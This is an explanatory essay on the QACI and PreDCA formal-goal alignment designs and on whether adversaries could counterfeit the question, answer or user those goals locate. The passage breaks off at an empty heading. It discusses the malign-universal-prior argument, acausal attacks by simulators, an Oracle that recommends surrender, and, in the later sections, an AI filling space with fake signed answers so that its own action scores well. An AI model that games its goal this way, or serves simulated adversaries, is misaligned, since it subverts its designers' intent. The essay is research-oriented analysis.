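# Can an adversary counterfeit the question, answer or user that a formal AI goal points to? QACI and PreDCA

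## What is a located input, and why would anyone counterfeit it?

A formal goal is a goal for an artificial intelligence (AI) stated as mathematics. Engineers usually give an AI system its aims by training it, rewarding the outputs they like and hoping that the learned habits carry over to untested situations. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, would rather write down an expression whose value is a utility function, a rule that scores every possible course of events. The AI would have to work out or estimate this function, then act to make the score high. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) and Vanessa Kosoy's Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA) are two designs of this kind. Both exist only on paper, since nobody yet knows how to build a powerful AI that would faithfully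 pursue such a goal.

Mathematics appeals to these researchers because an AI cannot tamper with it. Suppose engineers tell a very capable AI to keep a sensor's reading high, and the sensor measures how satisfied the AI's operators are. The AI can satisfy the operators, but taking over the sensor may well be easier. By contrast, an AI that doesn't know the millionth digit of pi can compute it, but nothing the AI does to the world will change that digit. If its goal depends on such a value, it gains nothing by deceiving people or rewiring equipment.

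Human wishes do not follow from arithmetic, so the expression has to refer to an actual person or to something an actual person wrote. It has to do so without a sensor, or the old weakness returns. Leake and Kosoy both put descriptions of entire universes inside the expression, along with a procedure that searches each universe for the right thing. That thing is the located input, a piece of data or a person that a formal goal has to find inside a described world before the goal has any content. A will that leaves an estate to "whoever the letter in my desk names" works similarly. Its wording may be beyond dispute, but anyone who can swap the letter can still take the whole estate.

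### Weighing possible worlds

Nobody can completely describe our universe, so the expression ranges over many world hypotheses, each a program or mathematical object that describes a whole universe and how it develops. Many of these hypotheses agree with everything anyone has observed and differ only about what nobody has observed, so the expression needs a rule for weighting them.

The usual rule is a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions before any evidence is considered. Its purest version is called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, or the universal prior. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that this prior gives a hypothesis a weight of 2^-n, where n is the length in bits of its shortest encoding. A hypothesis whose shortest encoding is 10 bits shorter therefore gets 2^10, or 1,024, times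 as much weight. Suppose that two programs, one of 500 bits and one of 510, both reproduce the evidence exactly and that no other program does. The shorter one gets about 99.9 percent of the total weight. A gap of 20 bits, which is less than a computer ordinarily uses to store three letters, gives a ratio of about a million, and a gap of 30 bits gives a ratio of about a billion.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) describes two well-known difficulties with this prior. First, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The usual reply is that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. Second, no program can compute the prior exactly. Both difficulties matter below, because an adversary might exploit the freedom in the choice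 of language, and critics have used the uncomputability to argue that no adversary could exploit anything.

The prior also ignores running time, so a short program counts as simple no matter how many steps it takes to run. The whole universe from its first moment can therefore be simpler than the Earth on a particular day, because the starting conditions of the universe may take fewer bits to state.

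### Accident and forgery

A search through such hypotheses can go wrong by accident. Suppose the located input is a particular string of bits on a hard drive. A sufficiently contrived decoding rule could extract the same string from the vibrations of a rock. If the search settles on the rock, the goal takes its content from noise. Ordinary engineering can make this accidental mislocation less likely. Designers can require a longer string, since each added bit halves the chance that an unrelated random pattern matches. They can also penalise decoding rules for their length, because contrived rules are long.

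Forgery is a different problem because the forger can study the test. If an adversary knows the string, making it longer only means the adversary needs a little more storage. If the search gives more weight to whatever is easier to describe, the adversary can put its copy in the most easily described place it controls. The adversary also chooses the counterfeit's content, so the resulting errors aren't random, and the AI ends up competently pursuing the adversary's aims. Capture means that the search finds a counterfeit made by an adversary, who thereby decides the goal's content.

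A thief or a hostile government has obvious reasons to tamper with a powerful AI, but people who worry about these designs have stranger adversaries in mind. Their worry comes from an argument about the simplicity prior.

### How a simple universe could breed adversaries

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the argument in a 2016 blog post about what the universal prior looks like. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) restates it step by step with worked examples. In the argument, somebody gives the prior a record of observations, such as everything a certain person has typed so far, and uses the programs that reproduce the record to predict what comes next.

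Many different programs can output what the person types. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the person's keyboard. A third simulates a different universe, in which somebody has built a simulation of ours, and outputs what the simulated person types. This third kind is a simulation hypothesis, meaning a world hypothesis in which some other agent computes the AI's surroundings. A program that takes this indirect route can be shorter than a direct one, and Xu uses a joke programming language to show why. The language deletes every character that does not appear ten times in a row, which makes programs very long, but it keeps Python's command for running quoted text as a program. For nearly any task, the shortest program in the joke language is therefore that command followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation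 marks. Any safety features of the joke language are then irrelevant, because everything runs in Python.

The simulation hypothesis can compete only if some simple universe contains intelligent agents. Xu uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule about their neighbours. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the rule in 6 bytes in one language, and a friend of Xu's counts about 4 of those as real information. Xu guesses 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could evolve and 2 for a procedure that reads out a cell at intervals. His total is perhaps 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. He compares this with the information in the observations themselves. He thinks a record that shows someone using this version of the prior for an important decision must contain at least a megabyte, so any program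 that fits the record will be long, and the few bytes that specify an inhabited universe will add little to its length. Both estimates are guesses, and Xu concedes that his reasoning for the second is somewhat backwards. The 8 bytes for life seems the least certain number, since nobody has exhibited a Game of Life pattern that evolves a mind.

Next, the inhabitants have to notice their position. If they work out that their physics is very simple, they can infer that a short program generates their world, and so their actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses a simplicity prior. They can then consider which parts of their world a short program would be likely to read out. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Humanity could control the output by moving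 iron. That program is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, but inhabitants of a simple universe could look for channels with more weight, such as cells close to the starting pattern, and send the same message through many of them at once.

The adversaries also have to predict well, or the evidence will eliminate them, but they have an advantage. An honest general-purpose predictor spreads its bets over all possible worlds, while the adversaries care only about worlds where someone consults the prior over something that matters and where the chosen language happens to make their own universe short to describe. Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion universes have a suitable language, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. By concentrating their bets on these cases, the adversaries gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to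 40 bits in the prior. They forecast accurately until the important moment arrives, and then distort the forecast.

No signal passes between the universes. The adversaries influence the predictor only because it takes seriously a hypothesis that contains them. Alignment researchers call an attempt to influence an AI in this way an acausal attack.

Kosoy thinks that Xu makes the problem look too much like a quirk of Solomonoff's mathematics. In a review posted under Xu's essay, she tells a story about a being whom wizards summon to save their world. The being wants a theory that explains its own observations, including why it is the Holy One and not a milkmaid. It calculates that many simple universes contain civilisations inclined to simulate a Holy One, concludes that it lives in such a simulation, and starts serving the simulators. Kosoy attributes this outcome to three features of its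 reasoning. The being preferred simple explanations, as any capable reasoner must, it was clever enough to estimate what sorts of civilisation simple universes produce, and its hypotheses referred directly to its own observations, a habit she calls Cartesian.

That last habit makes a hypothesis longer, because physics alone does not determine what an observer will see. The hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which locates the observer in the universe and translates matter into observations. Specifying "this camera, on this planet, read in this way" takes many bits in a universe as large as ours. Simulators can shorten their bridge rule by placing the AI's viewpoint in the simplest spot they control. Kosoy proposes to do without bridge rules, which is one purpose of infra-Bayesian physicalism, her theory of hypotheses that give the AI's viewpoint no special place. Christiano, replying to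 her in the same thread, agreed that this removes one of the adversaries' advantages but doubted that it removes enough. He pointed out that a safeguard that acts only when the AI is confident needs the true hypothesis to come within about 30 bits of the malign ones, since otherwise the malign ones hold more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight.

Xu extends this argument from prediction to formal goals. He considers Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the Solomonoff prior to construct a utility function for the entire future. Few decisions would matter more, so adversaries would concentrate on this one, and Xu expects the resulting utility function to represent some simulated universe's values. A goal with a located input uses the prior somewhat differently, because it adds tests for what counts as the right person or the right data. But it still weighs world hypotheses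 by simplicity and depends entirely on what the search finds in them.

### Does the argument hold up?

Two objections have fairly good answers. The first is that adversaries with opposite aims should cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls off exponentially with complexity, so a single simple universe may dominate a given version of the prior, and that a hundred equal rivals could agree to each act with a probability of 1 percent and have all the influence when they do. The second objection is that a program that predicts honestly and later turns hostile must be longer than one that stays honest. That would be true if the programmer had to write the betrayal into the code, but in this scenario the code describes only a simple universe, and its inhabitants plan the betrayal.

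The output channel is a harder problem. Inhabitants of a computed universe can't tell from inside it which of its cells the program prints, and those who evolve late can't control what it printed earlier. Xu, following Christiano, answers that the honest hypothesis has the same problem. A program that predicts a typist also has to pick out an arbitrary place and time, and the adversaries' program only has to be simple compared with rivals that predict equally well. This shows that the obstacle isn't unique to adversaries, but it leaves open how much of their own world they would have to sacrifice to send a message they can never confirm anyone received, and how many of them would bother.

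John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that, given enough data, a predictor based on the Solomonoff prior is guaranteed to do as well as the best computable predictor in any computable world. Adversaries lose credibility when they make false forecasts, so in the long run they cannot manipulate the predictor. He added that the guarantee fails when the world contains the predictor itself or reacts to its outputs, and he expected the problem of malign agents to disappear once theorists learn to handle such cases in general. Christiano replied that adversaries need only recognise the decisions that never receive feedback and betray the predictor on those. Wentworth liked this framing. Christiano's reply is what matters for formal goals, because an AI that reads its utility function off the wrong person gets no feedback revealing the mistake, and can serve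 that person well without noticing it.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic doubt in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Presentations of the argument have the adversaries searching through universes for places where somebody uses the prior. But the prior is uncomputable, and the adversaries live inside a program, so they can neither run the prior nor simulate anyone who does. They can simulate somebody using a practical approximation, but such an approximation will favour programs that finish quickly, and a universe that has to evolve life before it produces anything useful is about the slowest kind of program. The adversaries can therefore influence only the exact prior, which they cannot reason about. He adds that if they simulate a user whose approximation includes their own universe, the simulation also contains them and always lags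 behind, so by the time they see their output being read, it is too late to choose it.

The first reply to nostalgebraist was that manipulating a process takes far less power than reproducing it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a second government to experiment on. On this view the exact prior is a useful idealisation, like a worst-case analysis of a program's running time, and one may assume that clever inhabitants approximate it well. nostalgebraist answered with a comparison from fluid dynamics. A tiny amount of friction changes the answer only slightly in some problems, but in others it creates a thin layer of quite different behaviour, and a theory that leaves friction out gets even the large-scale flow wrong. He suspects that a prior containing agents who model that same prior is like the second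 kind of problem. Neither side has produced a calculation. His objection does seem stronger against real machines than against a formal goal, since the expression that defines such a goal may contain an uncomputable prior even though the AI can only estimate the expression's value. Part of the objection still applies to formal goals, because the adversaries would have to foresee that somebody wrote the expression.

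The argument may not need the uncomputable mathematics. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, illustrates this with an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether, in ten years, the President will approve of having gone to war with a neighbouring alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. Ordinary evidence favours war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating a lone Oracle at a pivotal moment takes little compute, and that there are probably millions of such simulations for every real case, so it is probably in one. It also estimates that values like the aliens' are more common among civilisations than human ones. The simulators will therefore probably show it an approving President if it recommends surrender, so it recommends surrender.

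Matolcsi blames the result mainly on the fact that the humans asked for a probability. A decision in the real world affects vastly more than the same decision in a small simulation, so weighting the possibilities by what is at stake would have favoured the real world even if simulations were far more numerous. It is unclear whether this remedy also works for located inputs, because determining what is at stake requires a utility function, which the search is supposed to find.

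Commenters questioned whether anyone could infer what simulators want, since every demand has an opposite that is equally likely without evidence. Matolcsi granted that the inference is speculative, but thought a superintelligent AI would learn something about the distribution of simulators' values, and that any information is enough. He also thought all simulators share one demand, which is that we hand power to an AI that would work out what the likely simulators want and do it. He nevertheless doubts that the argument matters in practice in the medium term.

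Cole Wyeth, a long-standing sceptic of the malign prior argument, moved part of the way towards it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had thought that if the prior gives weight to simulations, then so should we, and there is no real attack. He changed his mind because the prior doesn't favour the hypothesis that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. It treats the interior of a star as an equally likely source of its observations. A non-malign hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the observations come from a robot or a brain, whereas a hypothesis in which a civilisation simulates only decision-makers avoids most of those bits.

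Wyeth calls the real world Predictoria and the simulators' world Adversaria, and he quotes a comparison of their lengths by Wei Dai, a fellow participant in the debate. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, and suppose that both worlds obey the same physics P but start differently. The genuine hypothesis has the length

K(P) + K(start of Predictoria, given P) + K(pointer to the planet),

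and the simulated one

K(P) + K(start of Adversaria, given P) + K(pointer to the simulation).

The simulation equipment adds nothing, because it arises during Adversaria's history. If the remaining terms are about equal, each simulation weighs about as much as the original, and Adversaria can gain 40 bits by running a trillion of them. Wei Dai adds that this requires civilisations like Adversaria not to be much rarer than civilisations like Predictoria.

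Wyeth thinks this leaves out the moment at which a simulation interferes, which the description must specify. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so as time passes without interference, Predictoria should come to believe that it is not in that kind of simulation, though this may take many years. He also says Adversaria must be simple, evolve intelligence early enough that late dates do not lengthen the description, have enormous computing power and care a great deal about worlds it will never touch. Even if it meets every requirement, he does not expect it to beat the alternatives by much, and he guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

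His argument from time is less reassuring for a located input than for a forecast. To falsify a forecast, simulators must eventually make the simulated world depart from its usual course, so each uneventful day is evidence against them. But they can supply a false answer or user by placing it, from the start, somewhere the AI cannot look, and they don't have to interfere with the simulation after that.

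There has been little debate since then. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the online forum LessWrong that was last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts from 2018 onwards, and Wyeth's is the most recent. As one reviewer of Xu's essay complained, nobody has estimated how many short programs contain would-be adversaries and how many contain people who use the prior to make decisions, and verbal argument is a poor way to compare the two numbers. Xu calls the argument closer to an existence claim, because one simple universe with interested inhabitants would be enough. That makes it hard to refute or confirm. A designer who means to stake the whole future on one search has reason to take the argument seriously even at probabilities that would be negligible elsewhere.

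### Where the adversary stands

Adversaries need not live in another universe, and what they can forge depends a good deal on where they are.

An adversary may come later in our own history, most obviously an AI, either the one with the formal goal or a rival. After its launch, it could spread through space and fill the matter it controls with copies of the located input, in the form that is easiest to find. It shares our past, so it can learn exactly what the genuine input looked like. But it cannot change that input, and any rule that restricts the search to times before the AI's launch excludes its copies.

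The adversary may also live elsewhere in the same universe, as an alien civilisation too distant for any signal to reach us, or in another quantum branch. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a random physical event occurs in some branch, and the branches no longer affect one another. In both cases, the genuine item and the forgery belong to the same world hypothesis, with the same laws and starting conditions, so comparing the simplicity of the laws does not distinguish them. These adversaries may well have lived before us, which makes a rule about dates less useful. But they have never seen the item they want to copy, so they must guess it or produce a great many variants.

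The last position an adversary can take is outside the AI's world, as its simulator. The genuine input and the counterfeit then belong to different world hypotheses, whose relative weight depends on the disputed sums above. A simulator controls everything in the simulated world, including its past. It can also pose as the person the AI is meant to serve, on the grounds that it started the computation in which the AI runs.

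The located input in QACI is a long random string of bits that a person stores on a computer as a marker to search for, together with the answer the person later writes. The AI's utility function is whatever the person would have answered if the stored string had instead been a question about what the AI should value.

In PreDCA, the AI looks for a person. It searches each hypothesis for agents who could have prevented its program from running, and picks out the user from among them. It then infers the user's utility function from their behaviour and pursues it.

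## How does QACI find a question and its answer in a described world?

A run of QACI starts when a program on the user's computer fills a file with a gigabyte or more of random data, perhaps from webcam noise. Leake calls this file the question. The user, who knows the whole plan, opens the file, spends some days thinking and writing, and stores an answer on the same computer. The operators launch the AI only after the answer is stored. The file never contains the real request, such as a request for a good way to score actions, so the AI has to estimate what the user would have answered if it had.

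The gibberish string, which Leake calls a blob, works as an address that should lead a search to one computer at one time. The timing is meant to protect the user from manipulation. An AI that questioned its user directly could manipulate them into giving whatever answer made its job easiest, but it cannot influence what they did in a week that ended before its launch. The idea of serving a past version of the user comes from PreDCA.

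The user's real answer matters little. In Leake's first sketch of the plan, the AI did nothing until that answer arrived. By the time of Leake's *An Evangelion Dialogue Explaining the QACI Alignment Plan* (2023), the user writes an answer only if the file does not look random. The real user finds noise, so there is nothing to answer. The resulting formula contains the real question but no real answer.

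### What the location function computes

Leake and Persson set out the whole formula in *Formalizing the QACI Alignment Formal-Goal* (2023). Julia Persson worked with Leake at Orthogonal, a small research organisation. The core of their formula is a function called Loc, which measures how easily a search can find a given blob in a given universe. It takes four inputs:

- α, the starting state of the universe, which also fixes how the universe develops;
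- δ, a distribution that spreads weight over world-states, where a world-state is a complete description of the universe at one moment;
- b, the blob;
- ξ, some background information that several searches can share.

Loc locates a blob by returning a weighted collection of functions for replacing it, each written γ. Given a new blob of the same length, each γ returns an entire world-state with the new blob in place of the old one.

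Each γ comes from a decoder pair, two programs called f and g. The program f takes a world-state apart into a blob and a remainder, τ, which holds everything else in the universe. The program g puts a blob and a remainder back together. For a world-state ω in which f finds b, the pair contributes this much weight to γ:

simplicity of (f, g) given ξ × δ(ω) × average over b′ of [SimilarPasts(ω, g(b′, τ)) ÷ (running time of g + running time of f)]

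Here b′ runs over every possible blob of the right length. Loc adds up the contributions of all pairs.

A pair counts only if f reads back whatever blob g writes in, along with the same τ. This excludes an f that ignores the universe and always outputs b, since it would still output b after g had written a different blob.

The simplicity weight is higher for a pair of programs that finds the blob's bits in the world than for one that carries them in its own code. Leake and Persson measure f and g jointly, so information that both programs need counts only once. The background information ξ also lets different searches share information without counting it each time. For example, ξ might describe how to get the contents of one particular laptop's memory out of the laws of physics, so that each search has to specify only a date and a range of memory. The remainder τ doesn't lower the weight,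 however large it is, because f computes it from the world-state. In the version of the simplicity weight that Leake and Persson suggest, each further bit of description divides the weight by four, rather than by two as in the usual simplicity prior. This steeper rate makes the total over all programs finite.

Dividing by running time is a milder penalty. A pair that takes twice as long gets half the weight, so taking a million times as long reduces a pair's weight only about as much as 20 extra bits would at the usual rate of one halving per bit. The penalty still counts against decoders that do a lot of computation to find a blob that a simple decoder could read directly.

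The round trip alone leaves g too much freedom. It could insert the new blob and also rearrange half the galaxy, as long as f could undo the rearrangement. Leake's dialogue raises this problem and adds SimilarPasts, which measures how alike the original and altered worlds are by comparing their histories. For each earlier state ω₁, it multiplies the weight of ω₁ in the universe, the weight of the original state among the futures of ω₁, and the weight of the altered state among the same futures, then adds up the products for all ω₁. Two states score highly if both could easily have developed from the same past.

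Finally, Loc has to choose ω. A blob may sit in memory for years, so f finds it in many world-states, and Loc is supposed to keep only the heaviest according to δ. In the model of physics that Leake and Persson sketch, a state's weight is proportional to the weight of its quantum branch multiplied by 1/(n+1)², where n is the number of computing steps since the search's starting point. Within a branch, the heaviest match is therefore the earliest. Leake and Persson chose this rule so that the original would outweigh copies made later.

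### A world of twelve bits

A very small universe makes these terms easier to follow. The one below is an invented illustration and does not come from Leake or Persson. Its world-state is a row of twelve cells, each holding 0 or 1, and cells 5 to 8 are the memory of a computer. The universe starts as

0100 0000 0010

At the first step cell 3 switches on and a random event fills the memory. History splits into 16 branches of equal weight, one for each pattern that four cells can hold. In the user's branch the state is now

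0110 1011 0010

and the blob b is 1011. The obvious f copies out cells 5 to 8 and leaves the other eight cells, 0110 0010, as the remainder τ. To insert the blob 0000, g writes it into the gap, which gives

0110 0000 0010

Given this state, f returns 0000 and the same τ. It also recovers each of the other 15 blobs with the same τ, so the pair passes the round-trip test.

In this example, SimilarPasts counts only the starting state as a shared past. Each of the 16 states that g can write is a real branch that follows from the start with a weight of 1/16, so the obvious pair gets the full score. Another g could write in the blob and also flip cell 12 whenever the blob is anything other than 1011, with an f that flips the cell back before it reports τ. This pair also passes the round-trip test, but 15 of its 16 states end in 0011, which happens in no branch, so its average is a sixteenth of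 the obvious pair's. Its programs must also contain the pattern 1011 to determine when to flip cell 12. That takes about four bits, which reduces the pair's weight by another factor of 16 at the usual halving per bit. If the running times are similar, the second pair has about 1/256 of the weight of the obvious one.

Accidental matches are common in a world this small. Reading leftwards from cell 5 also gives 1011. The matching g would overwrite cells 2 to 4, whose contents are the same in every branch, so only two of its 16 states could have occurred and SimilarPasts gives it a lower score. An f could also force a match by reading cells 9 to 12, which hold 0010, and flipping the first and last digits. With the right list of flips, any four cells yield any four-bit blob. But the list is as long as the blob, so it takes four bits here and billions of bits for a gigabyte file.

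At the second step cell 1 switches on, and the user's branch becomes

1110 1011 0010

The memory has not changed, so f finds 1011 again. The earlier state's weight is proportional to 1/4 and the later state's to 1/9, and Loc should keep the earlier one.

It is doubtful that the printed formula does this. Leake and Persson's prose describes a contest among all the states in which the pair works. In the formula, τ appears inside the contest but is also a variable in the outer sum, so, read literally, states compete only if they have the same remainder. The two states above have different remainders, 0110 0010 and 1110 0010, so neither eliminates the other, and the later one survives with four ninths of the earlier one's weight. In Leake's dialogue, f and ω together determine τ, which fits the prose better. Neither text discusses the discrepancy, which follows from the notation. The formula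 would be easy to repair, but as printed it only discounts later copies that it was meant to exclude.

### From the question to a score

Once Loc has found the question, QACI can change it. In the small universe, suppose that the inhabitants treat 0000 as a request and every other pattern as noise. After g has written 0000 into the memory, they think about it, and at the second step they store an answer in the same four cells:

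1110 1001 0010

QACI identifies this answer indirectly, by going through every answer the user might have given, working out the blob that would contain it, and running Loc on that blob. It weights each answer by how easily Loc finds its blob. This rule alone would favour whatever strings are easiest to find, such as long rows of zeros, so the user must prefix the answer with a signature computed from both the answer and the question. Leake and Persson set the signature's length at 2³¹ bits, about 268 megabytes, and require a computation so demanding that neither the AI nor a legitimate decoder could carry it out.

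Suppose the toy signature and the answer each have two bits. If the signature for the answer 01 is 10, then the stored blob 1001 is a properly signed 01. Signatures this short make false matches likely. For example, cells 1 to 4 now hold 1110, which would be a signed 10 if the signature for 10 happened to be 11. The shared information ξ helps against such false matches. If ξ already describes cells 5 to 8 as the computer's memory, the search for the answer can reuse that description without adding complexity, whereas a decoder for cells 1 to 4 must include its own.

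The question search passes the universe α, the information ξ and the altered world-state to the answer search. The futures of that world-state become the distribution δ in which Loc looks for the answer. So if the question search locates the wrong computer, the answer search looks for an answer in that computer's future.

The answer must be a piece of mathematics in a formal language that evaluates to a function giving every action available to the AI a score between 0 and 1. In Leake's earlier descriptions, the user supplied a utility function over whole courses of events, but Leake and Persson saw no clear advantage in that. Their AI takes one action, such as issuing one command to a computer, and then halts. In Leake's dialogue, this action is expected to build and launch a better AI.

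No one could write down the right scores for every action in a week, so the user's answer may instead be an expression that calls QACI again with a new question, such as the user's notes so far and a request to continue. A second counterfactual user then gets a week with those notes, and this can repeat for as many rounds as they like. They can also arrange the calls in a large network, so that if one user has an accident or types nonsense, another user's answer can make up for it. Leake thinks of this as a way to let people reflect for a very long time on what they value. All the calls reuse the same question location, because searching for it again each time would let errors accumulate.

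Since an answer may contain any computation, however long, the users also have something like an oracle for mathematics. Running a program they don't understand would be dangerous. Leake suggested in a forum comment that the counterfactual researchers could decline to use this ability, or wait until they had proofs that a computation was safe.

The complete expression, called Score, sums over everything the AI does not know about its situation. For each combination it takes these steps:

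1. It picks a starting state α. Leake and Persson write the start as a tape for a universal quantum computer, read the tape as a binary number N, and give it a weight proportional to 1/(N+1)².
2. It picks the shared information ξ, weighted by simplicity.
3. It searches the history of α for a first observation, a very large file that helps to identify our world and that the operators prepare before the question exists.
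4. It searches the futures of that state for a second observation, which dates from between the question and the launch.
5. It searches the futures of the first observation for the question, and requires the second observation to lie in the question's future more than the question lies in the observation's.
6. It inserts the opening request, finds the answers and evaluates them as scoring functions.

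Score multiplies the weights from all these steps, so a universe counts for more if it is simple and the observations and the question are easy to find in it. It then combines the scoring functions, either by averaging them or by a bargaining rule. The AI must find an action with a high combined score.

One step is an exception to this multiplication. For each location of the question, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the resulting scoring functions so that they add up to 1. They do this so that a hypothesis doesn't lose influence when its answer is hard to find, as answers may well be when users reason for many rounds. The formula also implies a drawback that they don't mention. The simplicity weight is never exactly zero, so some contrived decoder can find a signed answer almost anywhere. If the question search has picked out a meaningless coincidence where no user ever lived, the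 rescaling still raises the tiny weights of these accidental answers until they add up to 1. The false location then influences the result as much as its question's weight allows, even though its scoring functions come from noise.

In the dialogue, Leake calls such accidents naive mislocations and hopes they pull in random directions, so that the genuine scoring functions outweigh them.

### Are the counterfactuals well defined?

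The search might also find the right file on the right computer and then change it in a way that makes no sense, even without an attacker or a coincidence.

Abram Demski, who researches the foundations of agency and decision theory, raised this in the comments on an early description of the plan. He said that counterfactuals are under-defined, and argued that if they are strange, the proposal will probably do something strange, because it has to rely on stranger and stranger ones. Leake replied that the counterfactuals might be defined wrongly but would not be under-defined, and granted that the mathematics might locate the blob in an unintended place or insert the new question in an unintended way. When Leake wondered whether Demski meant that the AI might estimate a good definition badly at first, Demski said he meant that the definition itself could be bad. He suggested that the AI stay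 uncertain about which kind of counterfactual reasoning is right, and be guided by its best estimate of how people would want it to reason. Leake thought that building human intentions into this part of the system would be difficult and plausibly unnecessary, since an accurate definition would be enough.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to define a counterfactual accurately. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, contrast two accounts. In the conventional account, the change is a small miracle that breaks the laws of nature at one spot and leaves everything before it unchanged. In the backtracking account, the laws hold throughout, so something earlier must have been different. Loc combines the two. The program g performs a small miracle on a world-state, and SimilarPasts then scores the result more highly to the extent that the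 unbroken laws could have produced it from a past shared with the real world.

*Why are counterfactuals elusive?* shows why the miracle alone is not enough. Replacing a block of clear air with a rain cloud would frighten people who saw the cloud appear from nowhere, but someone who asks what would happen if it rained isn't asking about that. For most everyday suppositions, there are either many ways to make the physical change or no good way.

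Random data avoid much of this trouble, although Leake and Persson don't make this argument. If a quantum process generates the file, every possible file of that length appears in some branch with equal weight, so a file that happens to contain a request in English is exactly as likely as the gibberish the real user found. The counterfactual user lives in a normal branch with a surprising file in it, and no cloud has appeared from nowhere. The argument is weaker for data from a webcam, since a different file would require a different picture and perhaps a different room. It fails in a universe with only one history, where nearly every altered state has a SimilarPasts value of zero.

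The file would still astonish the person who opened it. They know that random data almost never form a sentence, so they would conclude that they exist only as part of an AI's calculation. In the dialogue, Leake considers whether this could drive the user mad, and answers that people who understand the situation well enough would carry on with the task. The character who presents the plan claims to be such a person. The plan depends on users reacting this way at every round, though no one has ever been in that situation.

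Writing the formula down answered Demski's worry in part. Loc does assign a definite weight to each way of replacing a blob, as Leake had promised. It also made errors possible to find, including one in the definition of a future, which nearly every step uses. In their account of physics, Leake and Persson measure how much a state ω₂ counts as a future of ω₁ by multiplying two weights: the weight with which the universe, run from its beginning, reaches ω₁, and the weight with which it reaches ω₂ after more steps, again run from its beginning. Nothing in the product requires the history of ω₂ to pass through ω₁. Taken literally, the definition counts any later state in any branch as a future. SimilarPasts then no longer measures a shared past, because two states that parted a second ago score no better than two that parted billions of years ago, provided they occur at the same step with the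 same weight. The answer search would also cover branches in which nobody ever asked the question, and only the signature would tie an answer to its question. Leake and Persson don't draw this consequence, but it follows directly from their definition. They call that part a sketch, and in the dialogue Leake expresses no great confidence in it. A better definition would start the second run from ω₁.

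### The history of the design

Leake first posted the idea in October 2022, as an alternative to PreDCA. A version in story form followed in February 2023, and Demski commented on it. In April, Leake announced Orthogonal and named QACI as its main line of research for the time being. The formula and the dialogue date from June 2023. By then the plan had changed enough that Leake and Persson warned newcomers the story version was no longer entirely up to date.

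The dialogue ends with a list of open problems and a request for others to find what is broken. Through the same character, Leake says that the author has no education in mathematics and took on the job because hardly anyone else would. The response was modest, and the comments under the formula are mostly about notation. One reader asks what QACI stands for.

No later version of the formula seems to have appeared, and Leake does not seem to have announced the end of the project. *Epistemic States as a Potential Benign Prior* (Leake, 2024) describes an AI that continually estimates what a past version of its user would say after long reflection. It keeps QACI's counterfactual user but drops the search for a blob. To avoid a malign simplicity prior, Leake proposes modeling what the user believes without starting from a prior over programs. Leake calls most of the mathematics pseudomath. In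 March 2026, Leake's forum profile still listed Leake as head of research at Orthogonal.

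## Can a later AI plant a false answer in QACI?

In the dialogue, Leake describes how an AI launched after the user's week might attack QACI. It could fill the space it can reach with signed answers of its own, so that the search finds them instead of the user's. It could also build fake intervals, which are machines that each hold a copy of the question file and, if that file held a request, would return an answer of the AI's choosing.

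Leake lists both a rival AI and the AI that QACI itself produces as possible forgers. QACI's own AI could interfere with its mathematical goal because the program that defines the result describes worlds that contain the AI, including whatever the AI does later. Leake does say that the AI cannot steer the result, because the program takes no input. But suppose the AI picks an action that leads to a galaxy full of fake intervals, all of which give that action the top score. The fakes then exist in the described world, and if the search accepts them, the action does score well.

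The genuine answer also lies in a counterfactual world, where the file holds a request, and that world has its own later AIs, possibly including the operators' own. If the operators launched theirs as planned, with its question taken from the file, it would search for an English sentence followed by a long row of zeros. Almost any empty stretch of the universe nearly matches that, so the AI's goal would be close to arbitrary. A user who finds a request in the file should probably cancel the launch as well as write an answer, although the published plan doesn't include this step.

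### Accepting only what came before the AI

Leake originally proposed that the search find the AI as well as the question and the answer, and accept only intervals that ended before the first instance of the AI. This would exclude all the AI's fakes, because anything it builds comes later. In the dialogue, Leake similarly uses another blob to mark the AI and requires it to come causally after the user's answer.

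The rule has to refer to the AI's first instance, because an AI can fake a launch as easily as an interval, by building a question, an answer and a copy of itself in that order. But finding the first instance requires another search, most obviously for the AI's program. Leake and Persson expect to include that program in the first observation, which the operators prepare before the question exists. The earliest copy of the program would then be a stored file older than the question, and the rule would reject the genuine interval along with the fakes. To avoid this, the search would have to look for the program while it is running, which is harder to define. Even a perfect version of the rule would accept forgeries by a rival AI that somebody else launched first.

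The 2023 formula keeps only part of this idea. It requires the second observation to come later than the question, but sets no such condition on the answer. Leake and Persson do not explain the omission, but such a condition may not work. The second observation records what happened after the user opened a file of noise. If the file had held a request instead, events would have gone differently, and that observation may not have existed to compare with the answer's date. They add that they could also locate the AI's action or its running code, but doubt that this would help much with the failures that worry them.

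The condition on the question doesn't stop a later forger either. The AI receives the question and both observations as data, so it can copy them all and put the copied question before the copied second observation. A deadline, such as one week after the question, would be more direct, but the formula measures time in steps of a universal computer, and nobody knows how many steps make up a week in our universe.

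### Keeping the earliest match

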